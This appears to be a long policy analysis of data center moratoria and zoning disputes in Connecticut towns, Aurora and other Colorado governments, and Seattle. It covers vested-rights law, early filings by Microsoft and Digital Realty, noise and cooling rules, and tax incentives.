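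The town may have no say over the fuel cells, because the Siting Council, rather than the local commission, would probably decide on a power plant of this size. The same split has already occurred in New Britain, where the power generation part of a proposal to pair a data center with a fuel cell has advanced, according to the Hartford Business Journal. A local pause may therefore not stop work on the power supply, so Cromwell residents have reason to follow the Siting Council's docket as well as the commission's agenda.

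### Groton's path from a pause to a size limit

Groton, a shoreline town in southeastern Connecticut, had a similar dispute four years earlier. Two rival startups, GotSpace and NE Edge, were looking for sites that could use power from the Millstone nuclear plant. NE Edge, which GotSpace's former chief executive had founded, wanted to build two 250,000-square-foot data centers on wooded land south of Interstate 95.

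Members of Groton's planning commission thought a town official's ruling on how the zoning applied to data centers left them too little control over noise and large diesel generators, according to CT Examiner's *Groton to Consider Moratorium on Data Center Development* (2022). They were concerned that the developer might run the generators for "peak shaving", which means switching to diesel when grid power is expensive, as well as during power cuts. They wanted to finish new rules before anyone filed an application. One member, Kevin Fiftal, had worked with hyperscale data centers and asked that the moratorium treat smaller ones differently.

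On June 14, 2022, the commission adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet. It chose that figure because the official had found that other places commonly exempted data centers up to that size, according to CT Examiner's *Groton Approves One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers* (2022). The Day's *Groton approves one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* reports that the commission also stopped treating data centers as telecommunications facilities. This change was probably as important as the moratorium, because the telecommunications rules were never meant for a half-million-square-foot campus and would otherwise have applied again once the moratorium ended.

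The moratorium took effect on July 15, a month after the vote. A developer ready to file could have applied under the old rules during that month. NE Edge still lacked the fee agreement it wanted from the town council, which eventually ended the talks by five votes to one, with two abstentions, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Groton Connecticut ceases data center discussions with NE Edge with prejudice*. A town facing a better-prepared developer should not leave such a gap.

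Groton used its one-year moratorium to find out what local businesses needed. A survey showed that its large employers all ran fairly small data centers on their own premises, the largest being Pfizer's at about 12,000 square feet. Data Center Dynamics' *Groton CT blocks large scale data center projects thwarting NE Edge* reported that the commission voted unanimously in June 2023 to prohibit data centers larger than 12,500 square feet. At 200 watts per square foot, a data center at that limit would draw about 2.5 MW.

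This was a sensible way to choose a limit, and it let the town turn away hyperscale developers without harming companies already there. But the limit is so tight that Pfizer could expand its data center by only about 4 percent before reaching it. The survey also measured what existing businesses used, so it didn't show how large a data center the town's roads, water system or neighbors could tolerate. Groton never really tested whether a 50,000-square-foot building with good noise controls would have been acceptable.

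The limit kept NE Edge's campus out of Groton, but the company was soon pursuing the larger Waterford project a few miles away. Residents there raised the same objections, including a warning that the noise could carry 2.5 miles. The warning has some basis. If distance alone reduced the sound, a hundred cooling units that each measure 70 dB at 50 feet would produce about 42 dB at 2.5 miles. The true level would be lower because the air and the ground would absorb much of the sound. Groton's limit had moved the dispute to Waterford, where a state board ended it.

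### East Lyme's ban and New Haven's proposal

The zoning commission in East Lyme, which borders Waterford on the west, voted unanimously to ban all data center development indefinitely. The ban took effect on October 24, 2026. Anne Thurlow, the commission's chairwoman, had said in August that places all over the country were still trying to work out the effects of pollution, energy use and chemical runoff. Moritz and Lockhart reported that she favored keeping data centers out until more was known about them.

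East Lyme had more reason than most towns to expect a data center, although nobody had announced a plan for one there. Millstone is across the bay, and developers had already tried to build in Groton and Waterford because of it.

Thurlow's reason supports a moratorium better than it supports a ban. A moratorium ends on a fixed date, and the commission is supposed to have learned something by then. An indefinite ban sets no deadline, so a commission with no applicant will usually have more urgent business. East Lyme could fix this by setting a date to review its ban.

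New Haven considered a more cautious measure, a 12-month moratorium that would have given the city time to study the industry and write rules on where data centers could go and how they could operate. The City Plan Commission was due to review it on July 15, 2026, but it is unclear whether the Board of Alders has adopted it. The proposal covers conversions, which makes sense in an old city with little open land, but its wording might still miss upgrades to existing data centers. In Trumbull, a decades-old data center could become one of the state's first for AI despite a two-year moratorium, according to Pennello (2026), in *Trumbull could become home to one of CT’s first AI data centers*.

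### Acting before anyone proposes a data center

Connecticut towns have paused or banned data centers faster than developers have proposed new ones, Moritz and Lockhart found. Developers have shown interest in large sites in at least seven of the state's 169 towns and cities: Groton, Waterford, Wallingford, Killingly, Bloomfield, New Britain and Cromwell. That is about 4 percent, and several of those plans have stalled, so a town that bans data centers today would probably never have had one anyway. Experts attribute the limited interest to the state's dense population and high energy costs, according to the Hartford Business Journal.

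The past may be a poor guide here, however. Global Common estimates that its fuel cells could supply power for less than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, well below what Connecticut's industrial customers usually pay. If that is right, high grid prices will deter fewer developers in future, at least near large gas pipelines. Town of Cornwall's *Cornwall BESS and Data Centers PROHIBITION Sept 2026* (2026) adds that state agencies are actively marketing Connecticut to the industry, while many towns have little or no zoning language on data centers. (It also lists Morris as having a two-year moratorium, twice the length in the town planner's draft.)

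The best reason to act early is that, under section 8-2h, a town can't change the rules for a project once the developer has applied. If the town waits until a project is rumored, it has to write its rules in a hurry, in front of hundreds of angry people. Acting early also makes a lawsuit less likely, because no developer has spent millions relying on the old rules or can claim that the town singled it out. This advantage depends on the state. California requires a city to show an immediate threat before adopting an emergency pause, and a city with no project in view would struggle to do so. Connecticut has no such requirement.

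But a town that bans data centers without studying them may turn away a project it would have wanted, because it will never see the tax offer or quieter design a developer might have proposed. A blanket ban also treats a small server building for a hospital like a 300 MW campus, unless its definition makes an exception. And if every town follows East Lyme, developers will concentrate on the places with the weakest rules, which may be those least able to bargain.

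This objection is weaker than it first appears, because anyone, including a developer, can petition a Connecticut zoning commission to change its regulations. The commission must hold a hearing before it agrees, so in practice a ban means that the developer must first make its case in public and win a vote. That is a reasonable requirement for a project as large as Cromwell's. The main danger is that few commissioners will want to vote to lift a popular ban, even for a good project.

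On balance, the towns that acted early were right, but Groton's approach is better than East Lyme's. Groton's size limit stops projects that could overwhelm the town without restricting ordinary businesses, and a year of work gave the commission a reason for the number it chose. Towns with no proposal can start with a simpler step than either, by checking whether their zoning allows data centers by right, perhaps under an old heading such as telecommunications, and requiring a special permit if it does. If Cromwell had done that a year earlier, it might not have needed a moratorium.

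## Aurora: how residents moved a project and won a pause

Aurora, a city of about 400,000 people just east of Denver, had zoning rules for data centers well before its dispute, but its council still adopted a moratorium. By the summer of 2026 the city had nine data centers and allowed new ones only on industrial land, in airport districts and in certain mixed-use areas. It had also restricted their water use since 2023, according to Rocky Mountain Voice. Vantage Data Centers, which leases large data centers to other businesses, still planned one called Trident near homes in the northeast of the city.

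The council turned down a moratorium three times before it adopted one.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 10 | Pause on new applications | Failed, 6–5 |
| October 19 | Special meeting on an indefinite moratorium | Mayor canceled it for lack of votes |
| October 26 | Moratorium | Failed |
| November 9 | Moratorium, with a separate ban on tax incentives | Moratorium failed, tax measure advanced |
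| November 23 | Moratorium through September 2027 | Passed |

Vantage was already looking for another site by October 22, a month before the council adopted the moratorium, so it is hard to credit the moratorium itself with Trident's departure.

### What Vantage planned

The site plan, Trident Data Center at Windler, covers 108 acres at 23001 East 48th Avenue, according to *Vantage*, an entry in Baxtel's industry directory. It has two two-story buildings totaling about 860,000 square feet. Vantage planned the first building for 2028. The city was still reviewing the plan in October 2026.

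The two buildings would draw about 172 MW at the 200 watts per square foot proposed in Delaware City. This is a rough estimate, because power density varies a lot with the type of chip. The Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* equates 100 MW with the electricity use of more than 105,000 Colorado households, which use less than the national average. If Trident ran at 85 percent of 172 MW, it would use as much electricity as about 150,000 of those households. When the Federation made that comparison, Colorado had no operating hyperscale data centers, although developers had proposed or started building five.

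The neighborhoods in the dispute were Green Valley Ranch, The Reserve and Windler, the development that gave the site plan its name. Trident's distance from their houses would have depended on the layout. Two-story buildings of this size would cover about 10 acres, less than a tenth of the lot, so Vantage had room for a wide buffer. Generators, cooling equipment and a substation would have taken some of that space. The lot is smaller than the campus planned in Cromwell, so distance alone probably would not have kept cooling noise low at the property line.

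The council's power to refuse the project is less clear. In some mixed-use areas, Aurora treats a data center as a conditional use, which requires a public hearing and a final decision by the council. If Trident had needed that approval, the council could have voted on the project without restricting data centers elsewhere in the city. The mayor's later remarks about litigation suggest that Vantage had a stronger position, perhaps because the zoning already allowed a data center on the site.

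### The first vote, in August

Colorado's legislature had left data center regulation to local governments. In May, a state Senate committee killed a bill that would have set environmental and energy rules for large data centers, days after a competing bill to offer them incentives failed, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers kill bid to regulate data center industry* (2026). By early July, Aurora council member Amy Wiles was exploring local rules, according to Axios' *Aurora mulls data center limits* (2026).

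On August 10 Wiles asked the council to stop taking new applications while the city wrote those rules. The rules would have limited where data centers could go and required setbacks, buffers and special permits. Council member Curtis Gardner instead proposed ordering new rules without a pause.

Sentinel Colorado, Aurora's local news outlet, listed the opponents of each resolution. The ten council members tied on the Wiles resolution, with Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Stephanie Hancock, Angela Lawson and Gardner opposed, and Mayor Mike Coffman broke the tie against it. The council then passed Gardner's resolution seven to four, with Alison Coombs, Alli Jackson, Ruben Medina and Wiles opposed. The tenth member, Gianina Horton, must therefore have supported both resolutions.

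News reports differ on what the council rejected. Denver7, a television station, called it a six-month moratorium. Sentinel Colorado described an indefinite pause and reported that a separate six-month plan had been removed from the agenda at the start of the meeting. Some residents who spoke that night praised the six-month plan, so they may not have known it had been dropped.

Opponents of the pause said they didn't want to drive business away and that data centers bring the city a lot of revenue, which City Manager Jason Batchelor put at more than $24 million. That is about $60 per resident, a modest sum if it accumulated over several years. But the city already receives this money, so the figure is more reliable than a developer's forecast.

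Coffman objected that the pause had no end date, while Gardner's resolution gave the city manager 35 days to come back with recommendations. That was a fair objection in August, since a city that can write its rules in five weeks has little need for an indefinite moratorium. But within weeks Batchelor was predicting a final vote in late September or early October, and officials were still preparing tighter regulations in late November, according to The Denver Focal's *Aurora City Council Weighs New Data Center Rules After Vantage Withdraws Plans* (2026).

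Either resolution may not have stopped Trident. Gardner's rules exempted data centers already in the development process, and the Wiles pause covered new applications. The city had counted five data centers in that process in June. If Trident was one of them, its neighbors needed a stronger measure to stop it.

The council's composition helps explain the close vote. Four of the five members who supported the pause, Horton, Jackson, Medina and Wiles, won their seats in November 2025. Andrews, who opposed the pause, and Jackson won the two citywide seats in that election, with Andrews finishing 35 votes ahead, according to the City of Aurora's *2025 Aurora Votes* (2025).

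### The mayor changes sides

By late September, residents were coming to the council about Trident in particular. *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents* (Harford, 2026) reports that one speaker told the council members they would retire someday too, and hoped they would not be "betrayed by developers and government officials". New rules on cooling or setbacks would not have answered that complaint, because the speaker was accusing the council of betraying people who already lived there.

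In August, Mayor Coffman cast the deciding vote against a pause. On October 5 he set out to halt Trident "regardless of the litigation risk" from its developer, Vantage, according to Harford's *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project* (2026). This wording was risky because a mayor's public promise to stop a named project would have helped Vantage argue that the city had targeted it.

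Ten days later, Mayor Coffman called a special meeting to reconsider a moratorium (Harford, 2026, *Mayor Coffman calls for special meeting to reconsider Aurora data center moratorium*). He canceled the meeting on October 19, saying that an indefinite moratorium was unlikely to pass without the votes of some members (Harford, 2026, *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes*).

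It is unclear why the measure lacked the votes. The council had split five to five in August, so the same votes should have been enough with the mayor now on the other side. A measure that took effect immediately may have needed more than a simple majority, as an urgent moratorium does in California. Or one of the August supporters may have disliked this version or been absent.

### What Vantage asked for

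Vantage then asked the city to hold off on the moratorium and the new regulations while it looked for another site. In *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium*, Harford (2026) quotes a moratorium supporter who refused any delay and wanted rules that would prevent "another Trident situation".

The company's request was reasonable from its own point of view, because a citywide moratorium on new applications would have closed off every other site in Aurora and could have made Vantage keep the one residents most objected to. So a council member who mainly wanted Trident away from the houses had a reason to wait. But while the council waited, Vantage or any other developer could have filed an application elsewhere in Aurora under the old rules. The council could have dealt with this risk by passing a moratorium with an exception for moving a project farther from homes.

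On October 26 the council rejected the moratorium again while residents shouted "shame". Resident Gary Zimmerman told the members "you all failed us", and neighbors cheered (Harford, 2026, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*). Vantage's request, which had arrived only days earlier, may have persuaded some members to vote no, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

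### Why the November vote went differently

Coffman was pursuing a moratorium again by November 6, according to Harford's *Aurora Mayor Coffman pursues data center moratorium amid calls for new regs* (2026). It failed on November 9. On November 18, another version was headed for a vote along with a rule on relocating Trident, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026). The council passed the moratorium on November 23.

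One documented change is that the approved pause runs through September 2027, while Coffman had described the October proposal as indefinite. The end date addresses the objection Coffman raised in August. It also limits the pause to about ten months, the length Colorado's supreme court accepted in the Pitkin County case. But an end date would have been easy to add in October, so the lack of one probably wasn't the only obstacle.

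The other change is that Vantage left. Earlier in November, Mark Freeman, apparently speaking for the company, had said it had not decided to relocate. Harford reported that on the night of the vote Coffman was "grateful that the nightmare is over" and congratulated people on prevailing. The next day, The Denver Focal's *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026) relayed a report by the TV station 9News that Vantage had withdrawn its proposal.

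Coffman's remark makes the most sense if the council already knew about the withdrawal when it voted. Members would then have had much less reason to fear a lawsuit, because the company with the most money at stake was no longer asking to build there. Any member who had worried about trapping Vantage at the Windler site would no longer have had to. This is the most convincing explanation for the result, but it is an inference from the order of events. Individual members may have changed their votes for other reasons, and three months of angry meetings must have weighed on them too.

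### Whether Trident is gone

Residents got Vantage's Trident project off the land beside their homes. According to Harford, the company abandoned the site because of concerns about the nearby neighborhoods. It is unclear whether Vantage has canceled the project or will build it somewhere else, and nobody has publicly confirmed a new site.

A new site in Aurora would need a new application, which the moratorium should block until the fall of 2027 unless the relocation rule makes an exception. Vantage can afford either to wait or to move to a city or county without a moratorium. In September it arranged $2 billion of credit for early development across North America, and in October it reserved more than a gigawatt of transformer production for its campuses, Baxtel reports. Losing one site costs Vantage less than it would cost a developer with a single project, which may be part of why Vantage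 gave way without going to court.

Vantage holds another 35 acres at East 48th Avenue and the E-470 toll road, about half a mile from the Trident site, according to the directory Baxtel, which lists the land as a possible expansion. Another developer could also take over the Trident site. Residents of Windler and Green Valley Ranch therefore have good reason to care about the rules the council writes during the pause, even though the project they fought has left.

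The campaign against Trident did more to remove the project than the moratorium did. Vantage started looking elsewhere after the council had rejected one pause and the mayor had just failed to find the votes for another. The threat of a moratorium probably added to the pressure, since Vantage asked the city to delay it. The moratorium blocks new applications, but it has gaps, because a Microsoft data center is going ahead.

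### The ban on tax incentives

The tax-incentive ban that advanced on November 9 may have limited effect. Coombs pointed out that the council already votes on every sales and use tax incentive, according to Harford's *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push* (2026). A majority can already refuse any incentive, and a future majority could repeal the ban to grant one.

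Even so, these incentives can involve a lot of money. A city sales and use tax applies when the owner buys servers and again when the owner replaces them. In the earlier example of a project with $700 million of equipment, each percentage point of tax would bring in $7 million for each full set of equipment. Waiving three points would cost the city $21 million, nearly as much as all the data center revenue that Batchelor cited in August.

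The ban also suited a divided council. Members who opposed a moratorium because they valued the revenue could support a measure that protected it and show angry residents that they had acted. Developers can no longer use offers from Aurora's neighbors to bargain for a discount in Aurora, though some may prefer a neighbor that still offers one.

### The rules that the pause leaves time to write

Gardner's resolution listed two rules in August, a ban on evaporative cooling and a requirement for setbacks and landscaped buffers in certain areas, such as mixed-use developments. The council later debated several more. By December 1, Harford was describing both Aurora's moratorium and its regulations as new, but it is unclear how many of the proposals are in force.

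The cooling ban is well designed because it covers how heat leaves the building, which a rule requiring only closed loops would not. Residents had repeatedly raised the drought, and Kiowa County Press' *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers* put a large data center's water use at 1 million to 5 million gallons a day. The top of that range exceeds the use at any of the 65 sites that Cooley and Shimabuku examined, so it seems too high for a typical project.

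Two existing data centers in Aurora, both owned by the developer QTS, use a combined 300,000 gallons of water in their cooling system, which reuses it indefinitely, according to Sentinel Colorado. The median site in Cooley and Shimabuku's data withdraws that much in about two and a half days. Michael Grassmick, a vice president at QTS, acknowledged that data centers that need less water use more energy.

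The ban could make noise worse, because dry cooling needs more fans. Aurora holds data centers to the same noise limits as other businesses, which vary by zoning and time of day. Denver7's *Aurora city council takes first steps toward data center regulations* reported that Horton wanted the city to study noise more closely, even if that was expensive. The study would be worth paying for, and the council should have the results before it settles the setbacks.

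Setbacks alone do little to reduce noise, and noise limits set by frequency would do more. Moving the equipment from 1,000 to 1,200 feet away lowers the sound by less than 2 dB, and a row of trees blocks little of a low hum. A large setback would still have helped the people near Trident by keeping two-story industrial buildings and generator exhaust away from their houses.

Council members also disagreed about whether large and small data centers should meet different standards. Coffman thought they should, which seems right, because a small server building and a project like Trident have little in common except their zoning category. A single standard would be too strict for the small building or too loose for Trident.

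Some members thought decisions about energy sources should stay with Xcel Energy and state regulators, while Wiles wanted the city to have a role too. Denver7 reported that the city has no authority over energy impacts. Aurora could still ask developers to disclose their expected electricity demand and backup power, which would let residents check the claims made at hearings.

The September 2027 deadline is generous, given that the council first thought it could have recommendations in 35 days. Aurora elects its council in odd-numbered years, and the deadline falls about a month before the next regular election. If the rules aren't finished by then, members will have to decide during the campaign whether to extend the pause.

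### Other pauses in Colorado

Aurora acted later than several of its neighbors. Larimer County, north of Denver, had a moratorium by early May, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Denver's council unanimously adopted a one-year pause later that month, and Jefferson County, to the west, voted on a similar one the next day. By August, enough places had acted that *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data centers* (Wilson, 2026) described them as a group.

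After months of negotiation over the incentive bill, State Representative Alex Valdez, a Denver Democrat, argued that the industry would see its failure as a sign that Colorado was closed, and that Wyoming would get the economic benefits. Wyoming could well attract projects that only need land and power, but it is less likely to attract those that need to be close to customers in Denver. A tax incentive also would not have given the neighbors of any site quieter equipment or a wider buffer.

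Denver's council went further than Aurora's in admitting a mistake. After more than two hours of testimony about the CoreSite data center, council president Amanda Sandoval apologized to the people who live near it, Denver7 reported. Alfonso Espino, an organizer in the neighborhood, said the real fight would be over "what comes after the moratorium". Denver's pause is due to end in May 2027, about four months before Aurora's, so Aurora's council may see what Denver decides before having to finish its own rules.

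## Projects that a moratorium does not stop

A moratorium often does not cover the project that prompted it. By the time residents learn about a data center and persuade their council to act, the developer may have applied for approval or started building. State law then limits how far the council can change the rules for that project. *The data center debate comes to Denver* (Plautz, 2026) reported in March 2026 that a CoreSite project could lead the city to adopt a pause. CoreSite planned a 180,000-square-foot building that would use as much electricity as nearly 20,000 homes. *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2026) noted that the pause, approved in May, did not cover the building because it already had its permits.

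### When a project becomes safe from new rules

Under the traditional court-made rule, owners get a vested right to build under earlier rules only after taking substantial steps in reliance on a valid building permit, according to *Changes to Colorado's Vested Property Rights Law*. A developer could therefore pay for a rezoning and a long plan review, then lose the project to a rule change before construction began. Colorado's legislature responded in 1987 with a law that protects an approved plan for three years.

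Many states now protect projects earlier than the traditional rule does, some from the day the developer applies.

| State | What protects a project from a new zoning rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | The developer files a complete building permit application | RCW 19.27.095 |
| Connecticut | The developer files an application that meets the current rules | General Statutes section 8-2h |
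| Colorado | The developer applies for approval of a plan for a specific site | Revised Statutes section 24-68-102.5 |
| New Hampshire | The planning board gives notice of the application before the town gives legal notice of the new rule | RSA 676:12 |
| Massachusetts | The town issues a building or special permit before it first advertises the hearing on the new rule | General Laws chapter 40A, section 6 |
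| California | The developer gets a permit and does substantial work in reliance on it | *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976) |

In Washington, Connecticut and Colorado, a developer can lock in the existing rules while the council is still debating new ones. In New Hampshire and Massachusetts, the outcome depends on which of two notices comes first, or on whether a notice comes before a permit, so a town can make its new rules apply by advertising its hearing early. California gives developers the least protection, unless they have signed a development agreement or obtained a special type of subdivision map.

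Each rule has conditions that can decide whether a project is protected. Under *Connecticut General Statutes § 8-2h*, as published by FindLaw, filing building plans early would not have protected the Wallingford developer, who needed a zoning change first. Washington cities can write their codes to protect projects starting at a point before the building permit application. In Massachusetts, a developer who files a subdivision plan before the new rule takes effect can keep the old zoning for that land for eight years if the town approves the plan. New Hampshire also protects some projects at an earlier stage called design review, but private talks with a town, like those in Bow, do not protect a project.

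### Microsoft's application in Aurora

Microsoft wants to build a data center on land it owns near East 56th Avenue and the E-470 toll road in northeast Aurora. The building would be about 385,000 square feet, according to The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026), an unsigned report that cites city documents. Microsoft submitted a subdivision plat and its application in October and revised the application on November 20. The city set November 23 as the start of a review cycle, and the council passed the moratorium that night. Harford also reported on December 1 that the project was moving forward. Microsoft did not respond to The Denver Focal's request for comment.

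The start of the review cycle probably doesn't matter legally. *Colorado Revised Statutes § 24-68-102.5*, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a local government to judge an application by the rules in effect when the developer submits it. The city code of Fruita, in western Colorado, as reproduced by Zoneomics, adds that if a review has several stages, the first filing counts as the application. Aurora would probably have to count the first filing too, because Fruita's wording closely follows a definition in state law. The application must also be substantially complete. Even if Microsoft's October filing fell short and only the revision met that standard, the company submitted the revision three days before the vote.

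Members of Join Unite, the residents' group that had fought Trident, said the timing raised questions. The dates are weak evidence that Microsoft was trying to beat the moratorium, because they fit an ordinary schedule equally well. November 20 was a Friday, so the review cycle began on the next working day, Monday, and Aurora's council held all its 2026 votes on data center pauses on Mondays. The council had first voted on a pause in August, so Microsoft could have known in October that another attempt was likely. But a company that already owns the land and can submit plans for a building this size has probably been working on them for months.

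The size of the project is less clear. The Denver Focal's *Aurora Council Weighs 750-Foot Buffer for Data Centers as Microsoft Project Looms* (2026) put it at 1.5 million square feet, also citing plans that Microsoft submitted to the city. That is almost exactly four times 385,000 square feet, so the smaller figure may be for the first building and the larger one for the whole campus. Dan Bergander, a member of Join Unite, had asked whether this was the first of five buildings. At 200 watts per square foot, one building would draw about 77 MW and the campus about 300 MW, far more than the 172 MW estimated for Trident.

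Residents have reason to press the city on whether Microsoft's October application covers one building or the whole campus, because the application protects only what it covers. If it covers one building, Microsoft would need new applications for the rest, and those would have to wait for the moratorium to end and then meet the new rules. If it covers the whole campus, Microsoft could argue that the old rules apply to all of it.

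### What Aurora can still require

Microsoft does not yet have a full vested right. In Colorado that right arises when the local government approves the plan after public notice and a hearing, according to Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-68-103*. After that, a city can impose a moratorium on the project only if the owner agrees, if officials discover a serious hazard that they could not reasonably have found earlier, or if the city compensates the owner. The city would have to cover costs including engineering, legal and financing fees, but not the land's loss of value, according to Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-68-105*.

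Until Aurora approves the plan, it could also apply a new rule to it. A Colorado city can do this to pending applications when the rule is "necessary for the immediate preservation of public health and safety". On December 7, the council was due to consider a rule that would ban data centers within 750 feet of land zoned for homes and require conditional-use approval for those up to half a mile away. Gary Zimmerman, a resident who had fought Trident, said the Microsoft site was across the street from land zoned for homes, so the ban would probably block at least part of the project if it applied.

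The city would struggle to justify that under the exception. The data center hasn't been built yet, so an immediate danger is hard to show, and there is stronger evidence that data center noise annoys people and disturbs their sleep than that it causes disease. A rule against gas turbines without pollution controls would fit the exception better, because researchers have measured the pollution around Southaven. There is no report that Microsoft plans to use such turbines.

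The council has more freedom to attach conditions. Colorado lets a local government approve a plan on terms that are reasonably necessary to protect public health, safety and welfare, and an owner who breaks them forfeits the vested right. The council can also tighten general ordinances, such as building and fire codes, because a vested right does not exempt an owner from rules that apply to all property. Aurora is considering limits on vibration and low-frequency noise. If the council applies them to every property in the city instead of only to data centers, they will probably bind Microsoft even after it has an approved plan.

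Council member Amy Wiles hoped the city could instead find Microsoft land a little farther from homes. Vantage left Trident's site without a final vote against it, so persuasion can work. But the moratorium makes it harder to persuade Microsoft to move, because it would block an application for a different site in Aurora unless the council made an exception. The December report described the pause as covering most of the city, and it is unclear which areas it leaves out. Without an exception or a site in one of those areas, Microsoft would give up a protected application and have to wait until after September 2027 to apply again.

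### Seattle's two early applications

Seattle moved faster than Aurora, but its moratorium still did not stop two large projects. In April 2026, news reports revealed that four companies had approached the city's electric utility about building five large data centers, which together could draw 369 MW, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026). Mayor Katie Wilson raised the idea of a moratorium that month. Council members introduced a bill on May 19 and passed it 9–0 on June 9, and Wilson signed it two days later, according to the legislative history in Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127447* (2026).

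Digital Realty, a Texas company that owns more than 300 data centers, applied 11 days before the vote, GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI* reported. The bill had been introduced ten days earlier. The company wants to replace a former Bed Bath & Beyond store with a six-story building. Four floors would hold the data center and the rest a lab, offices and shops, according to GeekWire's *Data center operator reveals plans for downtown Seattle facility*.

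The moratorium seems to cover this application, since it forbids the "filing, acceptance, processing, or approval" of applications for data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes, according to *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (City of Seattle, 2026). But a city ordinance can't override the state's protection for complete applications. At the time of the vote, GeekWire wrote that permitting officials and possibly the courts would have to decide whether the pause could stop the project. By October, the project could go ahead, as could a nine-story data center in SoDo, an industrial district south of downtown, according to *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center* (Krieg, 2026).

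Krieg, who opposes the two projects, cites a Seattle Times estimate that they would raise the city's peak demand by nearly 100 MW, or about 5 percent. If both were among the five that the utility heard about in April, the moratorium still kept out about 270 MW, so a pause that misses the first projects can be worthwhile when more are coming.

Brian Miller of Seattle's *Daily Journal of Commerce* wrote in an article about an Equinix proposal in SoDo that filing early could help a developer avoid a moratorium or prepare a legal challenge to one. Neither Equinix nor Digital Realty has publicly given this as a reason for filing early.

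Early filing protects these projects from the new zoning rules but not from the rest of the review. Opponents of the downtown building have asked the city to require a fuller environmental review, which could delay it or lead to conditions on noise and generators. In the headline, Krieg told readers only that they could help delay the project.

Other developers can avoid the pause by keeping their projects below the 20 megavolt-ampere threshold. Colossus Data Center Advisors has proposed converting about 45,600 square feet of the complex that houses Starbucks' headquarters into a data center, which Connect CRE reported would operate below that limit. The owners called the filing a feasibility study and said they had no tenant, according to Baxtel's *20MW Data Center Proposed for Starbucks' Seattle HQ in Washington*. If the data center drew nearly 20 MW, it would use about 440 watts per square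 foot, more than twice the density planned in Delaware City. Mattoon's moratorium would have stopped the project because its floor area is more than twice the half-acre threshold there.

Seattle's exemption for expansions covers only data centers already operating in June 2026, so a developer can't open a new one just below the threshold and then double its size during the pause.

### An existing data center in Trumbull

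When Trumbull, Connecticut, adopted its two-year pause on September 9, 2026, the town already had a data center that could be converted for AI, Pennello reported. It is unclear which provision would allow the conversion, but there are two likely explanations.

An owner may not need the kind of approval the town has paused. Replacing old servers with AI chips inside the same building may require only electrical and building permits. New generators or cooling units outside are more likely to require a site plan.

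Connecticut towns also generally can't use a new zoning rule to end a use that was lawful when the rule took effect. In *Zachs v. Zoning Board of Appeals* (1991), the state's supreme court held that doing more business under such a use is not by itself an illegal expansion. The court also said to compare the character of the old and new uses and their effect on the neighborhood. A data center converted for AI would still be a data center, which helps the owner. But if it drew several times as much power and needed much louder cooling, neighbors could argue that its effect on them had changed too much.

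A town can address part of this problem through how it defines a data center. Hillsboro, Oregon, adopted a 120-day pause in July that covers new and expanded data centers. It applies when a data center would take up more than 20 percent of a site's floor space, construction value or electrical capacity, or more than 20 MW of that capacity, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026). An electrical test can catch a conversion that adds no floor space. In a place like Trumbull, the test would work best if the town also required approval for large increases in power, because otherwise the owner might not have to file an application.

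### Fairness and the incentive to file early

The case for protecting applicants is strong. A developer has to pay for surveys, engineering and legal work before a council can judge a project, and few would do so if the council could change the rules at the last moment. The protection also covers people far less wealthy than Microsoft, such as a family that has applied to add an apartment to its house. It discourages favoritism too, because officials must decide each application under rules that everyone could read in advance.

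But protection from the date of application gives developers a reason to file as soon as they expect a moratorium. In the Hill County example, a one-year pause would cost the developer $6.4 million in interest. If preparing its application early cost an extra $500,000, filing early would be worth it whenever the chance of a pause was above about 8 percent. Once a council has put a moratorium on its agenda, the chance is usually much higher.

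A longer public debate gives more developers time to apply before a moratorium takes effect. Seattle took 23 days from the bill's introduction to the mayor's signature, and Aurora took 105 days from its first failed vote to its successful one. Residents who campaign for a moratorium over several months may therefore prompt the applications they want to prevent. This gives a council that expects to act a reason to do so quickly, but it doesn't mean residents should campaign less.

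A rush to file can also hurt the developer. An application prepared in three weeks is more likely to be incomplete, and one that leaves out the cooling system or power supply may need so many changes that it counts as a new application. On balance, states are right to protect complete applications, but they should not protect ones filed after the town has formally announced a rule change. New Hampshire comes closest to this by letting developers rely on the current rules only until the town gives notice of a change, which keeps others from rushing to file after the notice.

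### What towns can do about pending projects

Local governments can't change the date that state law sets, but they can give developers less time to react. Larimer County, Colorado, adopted a 30-day pause on January 27, 2026, and on February 9 extended it to August 25, according to the inventory *Colorado Moratoria*. The 30-day pause stopped new applications while officials prepared the longer one. The county later added another six months. Milton, Georgia, also began with a 30-day moratorium, according to the City of Milton's *Council enacts 30-day moratorium on data center-related applications* (2026). Starting with a short pause is a good approach where the state allows it, but a Connecticut commission has to hold a hearing first and a California council needs evidence of an immediate threat.

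Towns can also require more information before they treat an application as complete. Seattle's ordinance directs the permit department to require every land use application to state the project's electrical capacity. A town could also require the cooling method, the number of generators and a noise study. These requirements are useful even without a moratorium, since residents need this information to judge a project. The town has to adopt them before the developer files.

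If a project has already applied, officials should assess how the whole campus would affect its neighbors, but approve only the buildings in the application. Approving a plan for the full site could protect phases that the developer may not build for years from a moratorium. Denver could block CoreSite's later buildings because the city had not yet issued permits for them.

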